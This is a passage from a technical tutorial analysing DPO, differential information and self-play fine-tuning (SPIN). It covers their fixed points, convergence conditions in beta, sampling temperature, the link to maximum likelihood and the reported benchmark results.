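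Pan and colleagues state that gradient descent leaves the probability of a response unchanged if it occurs in neither set. In a tabular model, the logit of such a response stays the same, but its probability can change. For example, if the pairs contain only A and B, a step that raises A's logit by 1 and lowers B's by 1 reduces the probability of the only other response, C, from 0.50 to 0.43, because the three probabilities must sum to one.

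Independence matters because the formula uses only the separate distributions of winners and losers. Suppose every pair consists of A and B, and a judge picks A three times in four. Then A makes up 75% of winners and 25% of losers, and the formula with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A. The labels imply odds of only 3 to 1. The formula fails here because the draws are dependent, since B loses whenever A wins. Pan and colleagues apply the formula to preference datasets in general, but judged datasets seldom consist of independent draws. They also present it as free of the Bradley–Terry assumption, but independent draws from p and q always produce Bradley–Terry preferences, as the pair calculation shows.

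Filtering can also introduce dependence. Dropping pairs of near-identical responses removes the same share of both orders, so w does not change. But dropping pairs in which the model's sample looks better than the data's response removes only one order. If the filter ranks A above C, it discards every pair in which C is chosen and A is rejected. A is then chosen in all the remaining pairs of A and C, and the odds of A to C grow without limit.

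Realizability means that the model can represent DPO's optimum, which equals p only at β = 1. When the model cannot represent this optimum, DPO finds the closest fit to the pair labels, which generally differs from the closest fit to p. For example, a model might have a single parameter x, which multiplies the starting probabilities of A, B and C by x², 1 and 1/x before normalisation. Supervised fine-tuning would set the probability of A to 0.517, while DPO with β = 1 and rejected samples from π_ref would set it to 0.530.

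With limited data, the loss may have no minimum. In the example, the chance that A is never rejected in favour of another response is 35% with ten pairs and 0.5% with fifty. Long responses hardly ever repeat, so training can saturate as it does on judged pairs with one label each. The density-ratio optimum then describes a language model only to the extent that the model generalises, by learning which features are more common in the data than in its own samples.

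### Differential information

In *Differential Information* (2025), Won, Lee and colleagues fix a target policy t and ask which preference pairs would make DPO turn π_ref into t. Their central concept, the differential information distribution, is the ratio t(y)/π_ref(y) divided by its sum over all responses.

Won and colleagues interpret this ratio as the evidence that would update one policy into the other. Suppose a filter accepts each response with a probability that depends only on the response, for instance on whether it is safe. If the responses it accepts from π_ref follow t, then the responses it accepts from uniform draws follow the differential information distribution. In the running example, a filter that keeps every A, 40% of Bs and 16% of Cs turns samples from the starting model into samples from p. Applied to uniform draws, the same filter gives the distribution (0.64, 0.26,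 0.10). They prove that such a filter exists for any two policies that give every response a positive probability.

Their first theorem says when provenance labels encode the step from π_ref to t. In their set-up the winners come from π_ref, which is roughly true if developers have fine-tuned the reference policy on the chosen responses. If π_ref/q is proportional to (t/π_ref)^β, the log-odds of a beating b are

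β log( t(a)/π_ref(a) ) − β log( t(b)/π_ref(b) ).

These are the margins of a policy equal to t, so DPO reaches t. The proof is the pair calculation above with π_ref in place of p. Solving the condition for q gives the ideal distribution of rejected responses,

q(y) ∝ π_ref(y) ( π_ref(y)/t(y) )^β,

and Won and colleagues prove that no other q leads to t. With t = p and β = 1, the losers in the example would have to follow (0.05, 0.18, 0.77). The policy then reaches p although every winner is one of the model's own samples, because the losers contain even fewer As. As the researchers acknowledge, drawing these losers requires knowing the target.

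If a model already matches the data (π_ref = p) and the winners come from p, the theorem implies that training moves the policy away from p whenever the losers come from a different distribution q. With losers from the original starting model and β = 1, the policy would move from p to (0.77, 0.18, 0.05). Taking losers from a weaker model can therefore cause overshoot even at β = 1.

Won and colleagues argue that their condition on q follows whenever t separates winners from losers by a larger log-probability margin than π_ref does, and π_ref by a larger margin than q does. In their proof, they assume margins so large that every predicted preference is close to 1, and then infer that the underlying ratios agree. This inference fails because margins of 10 and 20 both give preferences above 0.9999. The condition is better read as an assumption about how the dataset was built.

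By the second theorem, if the labels satisfy the condition, β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant is the only score whose optimum is t. The labels fix the scores at β log(t/π_ref), up to a constant, so a score can recover every possible t only if it takes this value whenever π = t. Using log π as the score at β = 1 would lead to the differential information distribution, (0.64, 0.26, 0.10) in the example, instead of p. The right score depends on the labels, so for a judge whose log-odds came from β log t alone, it would be β log π.

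Won and colleagues tested both theorems on a policy with 32 possible responses. They drew the reference logits from a normal distribution, divided them by a temperature to obtain the target, and chose the distribution of rejected responses to satisfy the condition at β = 1. Training with log π converged to the differential information distribution, and DPO converged to the target. Four other losses (SLiC, ORPO, SimPO and Cal-DPO) ended up farther from it, even after a search over their settings. The experiment confirms the algebra in a case that meets its assumptions, with plentiful samples and a separate parameter for each response.

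For real data, Won and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on two judged datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, at four values of β between 0.02 and 0.2. Models trained with DPO's score received higher rewards from a separate reward model than those trained with β log π. The researchers infer that these datasets encode the step from reference to target better than they encode the target itself. The target is unknown, so the higher reward is only indirect evidence.

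They also label responses by source to estimate the entropy of a trained model's differential information. They take winners from the trained model and losers from the reference policy, train a third model on these pairs with the score log π, and measure the entropy of its outputs. They hypothesize that learning high-entropy information helps with open-ended instructions and spreads the policy out, which would explain why chosen responses often lose probability. For comparison, they designed DPO-PG, a variant that always raises the winner's probability.

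| Mistral 7B trained on | Method | Entropy (nats) | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Pro | DPO, four values of β | 236–426 | 18.5–23.4% |
| Magpie-Pro | DPO-PG | 264 | 19.6% |
| Magpie-G27 | DPO, four values of β | 421–651 | 25.4–30.0% |
| Magpie-G27 | DPO-PG | 324 | 24.0% |

DPO-PG did better on eight question-answering benchmarks, while DPO mostly did better on Arena-Hard, a test of instruction following. The DPO run with the highest Arena-Hard score on Magpie-Pro has the lowest entropy in the table, 236, which contradicts the hypothesis. Won and colleagues treat it as an outlier because the third model passed a consistency check on only 28.1% of prompts, compared with 80.4% for a DPO run on Magpie-G27. The revised version, *Differential Information Distribution* (2025), adds experiments on Qwen3-4B and maintains that high-entropy information helps with open-ended instructions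 and low-entropy information with factual questions.

The argument linking this entropy to the spread of the policy is qualitative, and it does not hold in the running example. The starting model and p contain the same three probabilities in a different order, so both have an entropy of 1.03 nats. The differential information between them has an entropy of only 0.87 nats, which should indicate a sharper policy according to the argument, but p is as spread out as the starting model.

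## SPIN: repeating the round with fresh samples

When the losers come from π_ref, one exactly solved round ends at p only if β = 1; otherwise it stops short of p or goes past it. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) repeats the round with new samples from the newly trained model, so later rounds can correct the remaining error. If each round reaches its exact minimum, the rounds approach p only when β is above 1/2. The original experiments mostly used β = 0.1, where exact rounds would have made the error grow rapidly, but each round stopped long before its exact minimum.

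### The algorithm

SPIN needs prompts with one given response each, and a model that developers have already fine-tuned on such data. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample a response from the current model π_t for every prompt.
2. Train a copy of the model on the resulting pairs, with the given response as the winner, the sample as the loser and π_t as the reference policy.
3. Replace π_t with the trained copy, π_(t+1).

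The loss in step 2 is

L_t(π) = E[ ℓ( β log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − β log(π(y′)/π_t(y′)) ) ],

with y drawn from p and y′ from π_t. The function ℓ is normally the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), which makes L_t the DPO loss.

Chen and colleagues derive this loss from a game between two players, as does the 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues. The first player chooses a function f that is high on data and low on samples, by minimising the average of ℓ(f(y) − f(y′)). The second chooses a policy π whose responses have a high f, with a penalty of β KL(π‖π_t) for moving away from the old policy π_t. As in RLHF, the best policy is proportional to π_t e^(f/β), so f equals β log(π/π_t) plus a constant. If the first player may only choose functions of this form, finding f also determines the new policy, so a single minimisation replaces both steps.

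The official code from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) generates all the samples for a round before training begins, so the rejected responses stay the same while the model moves away from the policy that produced them.

### The data distribution as a fixed point

Theorem 5.2 of the SPIN paper assumes that p is realizable and that ℓ is convex, never increases and has a negative slope at zero. It has two parts:

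- If π_t = p, then π_t minimises the loss of its own round, for every β.
- If π_t differs from p, there is some β for which π_t does not minimise it.

The first part follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Suppose π_t = p. Then winners and losers have the same distribution, and swapping them changes nothing. Let m be the margin of a pair under some policy π. Swapping the two responses turns m into −m, so

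L_t(π) = E[ ( ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) ) / 2 ] ≥ E[ ℓ( (m − m)/2 ) ] = ℓ(0).

No policy can have a loss below ℓ(0), which is log 2 (about 0.693) for the logistic loss. The policy π_t reaches this bound because all its margins are zero.

For the second part, Chen and colleagues compare π_t with p. At β = 0 both have loss ℓ(0). As β increases from zero, the loss of p initially changes at the rate

ℓ′(0) [ KL(p‖π_t) + KL(π_t‖p) ],

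which is negative, so p has the lower loss when β is small enough. In the running example this holds for β up to about 2.4. A tabular policy doesn't need the restriction on β. At π_t, the slope of the loss in the score of a response y is proportional to π_t(y) − p(y), so some slope is nonzero whenever the two distributions differ.

In the proof, the next round returns the same policy because the gradient is zero at p. This inference requires the minimum to be unique, and whether it is unique depends on the loss.

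| Loss | ℓ(m) | Policies that minimise the round when π_t = p |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | only p, on the responses that p covers |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | only p, on the responses that p covers |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | every policy whose margins all lie between −1 and 1 |
| Linear | 1 − m | every policy |

The logistic loss is strictly convex, so Jensen's inequality becomes an equality only if every margin is zero. All covered responses then have the same score, and their relative odds are the same under π as under p. The loss does not constrain the probability of uncovered responses. If p were (0.5, 0.5, 0), the policy (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) would have the same loss as p, because C never appears in a pair.

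With the hinge loss, ℓ(m) and ℓ(−m) add up to 2 for any margin m between −1 and 1, so every policy close enough to p has the same loss as p. At β = 1, a policy ties with p if its odds between any two responses are within a factor of e, about 2.7, of those in the data. In the example, the uniform policy meets this condition. At β = 0.1 the permitted factor is e^10, about 22,000, and the starting model ties as well. Gradient descent that starts exactly at p would stay there, but it would not return to p after a small disturbance.

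With the linear loss, the average margin is zero for every policy when π_t = p, so all policies have the same loss. When π_t differs from p, the loss has no minimum. In the example, it keeps falling as the ratio of A to C grows. Chen and colleagues rejected the linear loss for this reason and chose the logistic loss, which flattens as the margin grows. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the linear version minimises the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) if the scores are capped, but SPIN does not cap them.

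Theorem 5.2 establishes that p is a fixed point and, for suitable β, the only one. Chen and colleagues infer from their theorems that the process converges to p, but whether it does depends on the stability of that fixed point, which Theorem 5.2 does not establish.

### How the error changes from round to round

Theorem 5.4 gives the result of one round, assuming the logistic loss, an exact minimum and a realizable optimum. It is the formula for one round with π_t as both the reference policy and the source of the losers:

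π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) ( p(y)/π_t(y) )^(1/β).

Taking logarithms and subtracting both sides from log p gives

log( p/π_(t+1) ) = (1 − 1/β) log( p/π_t ) + constant.

The constant is the same for every response, so it cancels in the log-odds of any two responses. Each round therefore multiplies the error in those log-odds by 1 − 1/β. The rounds converge to p from any starting model that covers the same responses as p when this factor lies between −1 and 1, which means β > 1/2.

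The table follows the probability of A, which is 0.50 in the data.

| β | Factor | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | −1.5 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.0002 |

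When β is above 1, the model approaches p from one side. When β is between 0.5 and 1, it overshoots p in every round, but by less each time. At β = 0.5 the update becomes π_(t+1) ∝ p²/π_t, and applying it twice gives back π_t, so the model alternates forever between (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) and (0.77, 0.18, 0.05). Every starting policy except p alternates with one other policy in this way. When β is below 0.5, the swings grow. At β = 0.1, for example, the factor is −9, and the probability of A goes from 0.20 to 0.9998 and then to about 10^(−64).

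An improvement in the first round does not guarantee convergence. At β = 0.48, the first round lowers KL(p‖π) from 0.275 to 0.246, but the second raises it to 0.378.

The threshold of 1/2 for β is specific to the logistic loss. The exponential loss is minimized at margins half as large, so its factor is 1 − 1/(2β) and its rounds converge for β above 1/4.

Li and colleagues prove a related result, a contraction lemma for β of at least 1:

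KL(p‖π_(t+1)) ≤ (1 − 1/β) KL(p‖π_t).

Substituting the update into the divergence gives (1 − 1/β) KL(p‖π_t) + log Z, where Z is the average of (p/π_t)^(1/β) over samples from π_t. When β ≥ 1, the function x^(1/β) is concave, so Jensen's inequality gives Z ≤ 1 and therefore log Z ≤ 0.

The lemma shows that the KL divergence falls in every round, which the log-odds calculation does not. But it covers a narrower range of β and understates how fast the divergence falls. Close to p, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the log-ratio error, so each round multiplies it by about (1 − 1/β)². At β = 2 the lemma guarantees that the divergence at least halves each round, but in the example it falls by about a factor of four, from 0.275 to 0.068, 0.017 and 0.004. For β between 1/2 and 1, the inequality for Z reverses and the proof fails, although the rounds still converge.

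### Sampling temperature

The theorems assume that the losers come from π_t. If they come from another distribution q, the round ends at π_t (p/q)^(1/β), rescaled to sum to one. This equals π_t only when q = p, so at a fixed point the sampler's distribution matches the data, but the model's own distribution may not.

Developers often sample at a temperature T, which raises the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them. A temperature below 1 makes likely responses even likelier. The sampler then matches the data when π^(1/T) is proportional to p, so the fixed point is

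π(y) ∝ p(y)^T.

With T = 0.7, the fixed point in the example is (0.45, 0.31, 0.24), which is flatter than p. Sampling from that model at temperature 0.7 reproduces the data, but sampling at temperature 1 gives too few As and too many Cs. In a language model, temperature acts on each token, so the formula applies to each next-token distribution rather than to whole responses.

Temperature also affects stability. Each round multiplies the deviation from the new fixed point by 1 − 1/(βT), so convergence requires β > 1/(2T). At T = 0.7 the threshold rises to 0.71, and β = 1 no longer reaches the fixed point in one round. In the limit of zero temperature, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so returns the same response every time. If p contains more than one response, the sampler can't match it, so no fixed point exists.

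### What the SPIN runs did

Chen and colleagues ran four rounds on 50,000 UltraChat prompts, starting from the model zephyr-7b-sft-full. The first round is the experiment described earlier. Each round lasted two epochs with batches of 64 pairs, or about 1,560 updates in the first round and 3,125 in each later one. The model card *zephyr-7b-sft-full-spin-iter1* confirms the learning rate and batch size for the second round. The last column of the table is the average score on six benchmarks, which was 58.14 before the first round.

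| Round | Pairs | Peak learning rate | β | Factor if solved exactly | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 5 × 10^(−7) | 0.1 | −9 | 60.80 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 5 × 10^(−7) | 0.1 | −9 | 62.12 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 1 × 10^(−7) | 0.1 | −9 | 62.97 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 1 × 10^(−7) | 5.0 | 0.8 | 63.16 |

If every round had reached its exact minimum on fresh samples, the four factors together would have multiplied the initial log-odds errors by −583, and the model would have put nearly all its probability on one response per prompt. Instead, its scores rose and its outputs stayed varied and fluent, so Theorem 5.4 does not describe this run.

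Small learning rates and short rounds can explain the difference. Suppose each round moves every log-ratio only a share η of the way to its value at the exact minimum. The factor becomes 1 − η/β. At β = 0.1, a round with η = 0.1 lands exactly on p, and one with η = 0.05 halves the error. The rounds converge as long as η is below 0.2. Real training does not move all the log-ratios at the same rate, but this simplified calculation shows how a β that is unstable in theory can work in practice.

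The logistic loss also slows training within a round before it reaches the minimum. Suppose the model's log-odds between a long response from the data and a long sample are off by 40. At β = 0.1, the exact minimum would change the log-odds by 400. After a change of 80, the margin is 8, the pair's weight has dropped to 0.0003, and training has nearly stopped. This is only a fifth of the way to the minimum, but the error has already gone from 40 to −40. A round that ends far from its minimum can therefore also end far from p. Where it ends depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and the length of the responses.

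Li and colleagues observed this kind of slowdown when they trained with the SPIN loss. The gradient norm fell from about 10^4 to about 10^(−4), which suggests saturation. If the scores had only fitted the labels on average, individual batches would still have had sizeable gradients, because the pairs' contributions cancel only over many pairs. Both *SPACE* (2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) report that SPIN can be unstable.

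Saturation would also explain why extra epochs in the first round could not replace a second round. When a new round begins, the current model becomes the reference policy, so all margins return to zero and every pair's weight returns to 1/2. The gradient is then strong again, even where the new samples resemble the old ones.

The choice of losers also departs from the theory. From the second round on, Chen and colleagues combined the new samples with those from the previous round, so half the losers came from an older model. In the example at β = 1, the first round reaches p. In the second, the losers follow (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), an equal mix of p and the starting model, and the exact minimum moves away from p to (0.63, 0.27, 0.10). Later rounds bring the model back towards p. Linearising the update near p shows that the threshold remains at β = 1/2, but at β = 1 the error now oscillates and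 shrinks by only about 30% per round, instead of vanishing in one round.

### Why a plateau in scores does not show a match

The average score rose by 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points in the four rounds. Chen and colleagues take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached a limiting point. But they had cut the learning rate to a fifth before the third round and raised β fifty-fold, to 5, before the fourth, because they expected a larger β to be more stable near p. With β that large, the last round would have changed the model very little wherever it started, since a change of 1 in the log-odds of a pair gives a margin of 5 and reduces the pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.007. At β = 0.1, the same change leaves the weight at 0.475.

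The benchmarks did not level off together either. GSM8k, a test of school mathematics, accounts for most of the final gain.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 60.41 | 63.40 | 65.19 | 65.96 | 65.87 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 |
| Winogrande | 74.19 | 72.69 | 72.30 | 73.56 | 73.72 |
| GSM8k | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |
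| HellaSwag | 82.85 | 84.38 | 84.96 | 85.41 | 85.54 |
| MMLU | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 |

(The first-round gain on GSM8k is 8.3 points by these figures, although the text of the paper puts it above 10.)

Even a real plateau in the benchmark scores would be weak evidence about the distribution of responses. All the benchmarks except GSM8k use the probabilities that the model gives to listed answers, and most only check which answer ranks highest. In the running example, p, (0.77, 0.18, 0.05) and a model that almost always produces A all get full marks on a question that tests whether the model prefers A to C. The score stays constant even as the policy moves far past p. The benchmark questions also differ from the UltraChat prompts, which are the prompts p gives responses to.

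There is also no reason to expect the highest score at p. After the fourth round, Chen and colleagues trained the model with ordinary DPO on pairs judged by GPT-4. The average score rose again, from 63.16 to 64.05, and the TruthfulQA score rose by about 5 points. If SPIN had already reached p, this training would have improved the scores by moving the model away from p.

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, supervised fine-tuning has the same target as SPIN, so any advantage of SPIN must come from limited data or from the way training proceeds. SPIN's starting model had already been fine-tuned on the same dataset, and one more epoch of fine-tuning lowered its average score from 58.14 to 57.23, whereas SPIN raised it. Li and colleagues ran both methods on other models, using 50,000 UltraChat examples, and found much smaller differences. For Qwen3-4B, the mean of four benchmarks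 was 64.9 after supervised fine-tuning and 64.8 after three rounds of SPIN. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 64.3 and 64.5. SPIN scored higher on GSM8k, with 86.3% against 85.7% for Qwen3-4B and 39.1% against 36.9% for Mistral-7B. These results don't show which method came closer to p. Some of SPIN's gains at β = 0.1 might even come from overshooting, since a policy that exaggerates the difference between data and samples can rank answers better than one that matches the data.

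*FormulaSPIN* (2026) applies the method to writing spreadsheet formulas from descriptions in ordinary language. On the NL2Formula benchmark, the share of outputs identical to the reference formula rose from 70.1% to 74.9% over the first rounds and then levelled off. On Sheetpedia, which lies outside the training domain, it rose from 63.4% to 69.1% and stayed near there. This paper also interprets the plateau as the convergence that SPIN's theory predicts. Exact match is closer to the distribution of responses than a multiple-choice score, but it still leaves two readings open. If each description allowed only one formula, a model that matched the data would score 100%, so a plateau at 75% would mean that training had stopped short. But a matching model could score 75% if many descriptions allow several equally common formulas. *FormulaSPIN* also offers a different explanation, that the samples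 approach the model's own ceiling and leave little more to learn, which could happen while the model is still far from p.

Outputs can reveal differences that scores miss. One UltraChat prompt asks how economic growth in the English town of Horsham compares with that of its neighbours. The dataset's response says it lacks current figures and refers the reader to official statistics. After three rounds, the SPIN model's response also begins by saying it lacks recent data, but then forecasts growth of 2.3% a year and attributes the forecast to a 2019 report by the consultancy PwC. One sample can't show how common such answers are, but it illustrates how a model can learn the typical opening of the data's responses without matching what follows.

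A more direct test follows from a lemma in the SPIN paper. For any function f, whether or not it comes from a language model, the average logistic loss on pairs of data and samples is at least

log 2 − JSD,

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. Here it compares the pairs in their original order, data first, with the same pairs in reverse. It is zero only when π_t = p. For the starting model in the example, the lowest possible loss is 0.569, compared with log 2 = 0.693 for a model that matches the data. Developers could therefore train a classifier to tell data from fresh samples and measure its loss on prompts it has not seen. A loss reliably below 0.693 would prove that the model does not yet match p. A loss of 0.693 would be weaker evidence, because the classifier might simply have missed a difference that exists.

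## Fresh samples at every gradient step: the link to maximum likelihood

In each round of SPIN, the model trains for more than a thousand updates on samples it generated before the round began. If developers instead drew new samples and copied the current model into π_ref before every gradient step, the average update would point in the same direction as a supervised fine-tuning step. Training would then have the same fixed points as maximum likelihood, for every β.

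### The gradient at the start of a round

When a round begins, the policy, the reference policy and the sampler are the same distribution. Every margin is zero and every pair has weight 1/2, so the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −(β/2) ( E_p[∇log π(y)] − E_π[∇log π(y)] ),

where the subscripts show which distribution y comes from. The second average is the sum of π(y)∇log π(y) over all responses. Since π∇log π = ∇π, this sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so it is zero. That leaves

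∇L = (β/2) ∇( −E_p[log π(y)] ),

which is β/2 times the gradient of the supervised fine-tuning loss. The calculation does not require p to be realizable, but it does require samples from π itself, without a changed temperature or a cutoff.

In the running example, with one logit per response, a fine-tuning step raises A's logit by 0.3 times the learning rate, lowers C's by the same amount and leaves B's unchanged. The first DPO step at β = 0.1 goes in the same direction but is a twentieth of the size. RMSProp, the optimiser in the SPIN experiments, divides each update by a running average of the gradient's size, which largely removes the difference in size.

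With fresh samples, β affects only the step size. Exact SPIN rounds diverge when β is below 1/2, but this loop is stable near p at any β if the learning rate is small enough, which in the example means below about 10/β.

The model's samples add noise to the gradient, although their average contribution is zero. At the starting model in the example, the fine-tuning gradient from one response has a total variance of 0.62 across the three logits. The gradient from one pair, rescaled by 2/β, has a total variance of 1.24, so the loop needs twice as many examples for the same precision. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) also warns, for a related method, that a gradient that equals the likelihood gradient on average may still have a higher variance.

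Renewing the samples but not π_ref gives a different result. The labels then push β log(π/π_ref) towards log(p/π) plus a constant, so the loop comes to rest at

π(y) ∝ ( p(y) π_ref(y)^β )^(1/(1+β)).

This is (0.34, 0.32, 0.34) at β = 1 and (0.47, 0.31, 0.22) at β = 0.1. The policy still depends partly on the old model because the pair weights vary with the margins, which are no longer zero.

The linear loss gives every pair the same weight, so the sample term vanishes at every policy and for every π_ref. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that SPIN with a linear loss and samples from the current model has the same expected gradient as supervised fine-tuning. The same loss has no minimum when the samples are frozen.

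### Self-contrastive estimation

The equality is older than DPO. Goodfellow (2014), in *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, derived it for a method that classifies single examples instead of pairs. Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) trains a model π to distinguish data from samples of another distribution q, known as the noise. The model's estimate of the probability that y came from the data is π(y)/(π(y) + q(y)), and training maximises

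V = E_p[ log( π/(π + q) ) ] + E_q[ log( q/(π + q) ) ].

If the noise looks nothing like the data, telling them apart is too easy and the model learns little. Gutmann and Hyvärinen, who introduced NCE, suggested fitting a preliminary model and using it as the noise. Goodfellow went further by copying the model into the noise distribution q after every step, and called this self-contrastive estimation.

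The gradient of V is the average of [q/(π + q)]∇log π over the data, minus the average of [π/(π + q)]∇log π over the noise. When q = π, both fractions are 1/2 and the noise average is zero, for the same reason as above, so the gradient of V is half the gradient of the log-likelihood. The copy q must stay constant during differentiation, as π_ref does in DPO. Setting q = π before differentiating would make the classifier output 1/2 for every example, and the gradient would be zero.

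*Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models* (2022) also uses frozen copies of the model as noise, but replaces them at an adjustable interval. It shows that when the interval is one step, the gradient estimator is the same as the one for maximum likelihood. SPIN is comparable to a method with a very long interval.

### When the model cannot represent the data

The policy stops changing, on average, when the gradient of the fine-tuning loss is zero. If no policy in the model class equals p, this normally happens at the policy in the class with the lowest KL(p‖π), although a neural network may also stop at a local minimum.

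SPIN's longer rounds have the same fixed points as training with fresh samples at every step. If a round leaves the policy unchanged, the gradient at the start of that round must be zero. That gradient is β/2 times the fine-tuning gradient, so the fine-tuning gradient must also be zero. A single DPO round on a limited model generally misses the maximum-likelihood fit, but repeated rounds reach it if they converge.

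In an exponential family, the condition takes a simple form. Such a family consists of the policies

π_θ(y) = h(y) exp( θ·φ(y) ) / Z(θ),

where h is a fixed base distribution, φ(y) is a list of numerical features of the response, θ holds the parameters and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. The gradient of log π_θ(y) is φ(y) − E_π[φ]. Averaged over the data, it is zero exactly when

E_p[φ(y)] = E_π[φ(y)].

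So at any fixed point the model's expected features match those of the data. Conversely, any policy with matching features is a fixed point. In a round that starts at θ_t, a pair's margin is β(θ − θ_t)·(φ(y_w) − φ(y_l)), because h and Z cancel. The margin is linear in θ and the logistic loss is convex, so the round's loss is convex in θ. If the gradient is zero at θ_t, then θ_t already minimises that loss.

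The one-parameter model described earlier multiplies the starting probabilities of A, B and C by x², 1 and 1/x, so it is an exponential family with θ = log x and features 2, 0 and −1.

| | A | B | C | Average feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.80 |
| Starting model | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | −0.10 |
| After one exact round, β = 1 | 0.530 | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.83 |
| Fixed point | 0.517 | 0.248 | 0.234 | 0.80 |

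The fixed point has the right average feature but the wrong probabilities, with B too rare and the other two responses too common. A second exact round at β = 1 already brings A to 0.517. The stability threshold for exact rounds rises from β = 0.50 to about 0.52 because the feature varies more under the fixed point than under the data.

Many distributions have the same average features as the data. Zeng and colleagues note that maximum likelihood with linear features is the dual of a maximum-entropy problem. If the base h is uniform, it selects the most spread-out of these distributions; otherwise, it selects the one closest to h in KL divergence. If the features were word counts, for example, the fixed point would reproduce how often each word occurs in the data, but not the word order.

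### Why the loss always starts at log 2

Every margin is zero at the start of a round, so the logistic loss starts at log 2 (about 0.693) for any policy. If developers renew the samples and π_ref at every step, the logged loss stays at exactly log 2 throughout training, even if the model is getting worse. Goodfellow points out that the objective of self-contrastive estimation likewise always equals −2 log 2, because each step optimises a new objective.

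The likelihood of held-out data is more informative, but the lowest value the fine-tuning loss can reach is the entropy of p, which nobody knows for real text. Developers can therefore see that the model is improving but not how far its loss is from that minimum.

The classifier test suggested for SPIN, which compares held-out data with fresh samples, does have a known endpoint, which is chance-level performance. Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, point out that training such a classifier requires only samples from both distributions. The classifier's output estimates the log-ratio of the two distributions, so it also indicates which responses the model produces too often or too rarely.

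In the example, the best classifier picks the data's response out of a pair 69.5% of the time when the other response comes from the starting model, and 53.3% of the time when it comes from the fixed point in the table. It takes about 26 held-out pairs for an accuracy of 69.5% to be two standard errors above chance, and about 940 for 53.3%.

The classifier needs features that the policy lacks. At the fixed point in the table, no value of θ brings the DPO loss below log 2. Another round with the same model would therefore detect no difference between data and samples, although a classifier that treats A, B and C separately would detect one.

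### One reference output per prompt

So far, p has been the true distribution of responses to a prompt. Zeng and colleagues note that demonstration datasets such as UltraChat contain a single response per prompt. The observed distribution for each prompt therefore puts all its probability on that response.

If a model could fit every prompt separately, both supervised fine-tuning and the loop with fresh samples would train it to always repeat the recorded response. Suppose many training prompts all have the distribution p from the example. The recorded response is A for about half of them, and on these the model's distribution would be (1, 0, 0). Over the whole training set, its outputs would be 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, as in the data. Yet for each prompt it would give two of the three valid responses zero probability, which makes KL(p‖π) infinite.

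A policy that has memorized the recorded responses is also a fixed point of SPIN on the training prompts, because each sample is identical to the recorded response and the pair contributes no gradient. A classifier tested on these prompts would do no better than chance, so the test needs prompts that the model has not seen.

A model can learn p only by combining evidence from different prompts. If it treats 1,000 prompts as equivalent, it effectively has 1,000 draws from p, and its estimate of the probability of A has a standard error of 0.016. Real prompts are rarely equivalent, so the result depends on which similarities the network learns and when training stops. The fixed-point equations for the training set don't determine either of these.

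### Why SPIN helped where more fine-tuning did not

In the original experiments, SPIN raised its starting model's average benchmark score, while one more epoch of supervised fine-tuning lowered it. If the first updates of the two methods point in the same direction on average, the difference must come from the data, the training settings or what happens after the first step.

Chen and colleagues ran the extra epoch on the full dataset of about 200,000 dialogues, but gave SPIN only the first exchange from each of 50,000 dialogues. The extra epoch lowered MMLU by 3.0 points and ARC by 2.7, but raised Winogrande by 1.6 and TruthfulQA by 0.7. In a separate run that started from the pre-trained model, a second and third epoch of fine-tuning improved the average by no more than 1%. In the comparisons by Li and colleagues, the two methods finished within 0.2 points of each other, which also suggests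 that much of the original gap depends on the set-up.

The use of old samples could also explain the gain. After the first update, the policy no longer equals the sampler, so the sample term stops averaging to zero and pushes the policy away from the old model's responses. At a small β, this push can carry the model past p, and the overshoot may raise benchmark scores. The push follows from the loss, but the scores alone are not enough to establish that it caused the gain.

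SPIN may also memorize less than supervised fine-tuning, which gives every training response the same weight however likely it already is. In SPIN at β = 0.1, a pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12 once its log-odds have changed by 20, or less than 0.07 per token for a 300-token response. This explanation is consistent with the roughly level scores over extra epochs in SPIN's first round.

A fourth explanation comes from Swamy and colleagues, who studied a similar puzzle in preference tuning. They used DPO to train Pythia models to summarise forum posts, either on a fixed set of judged pairs or on the model's own samples, ranked by a reward model trained on the same pairs. Training on the samples raised the win rate by 10 to 12 points across a range of dataset sizes, even though the samples add no information about human preferences. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used for sampling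 barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that more samples make optimisation easier.

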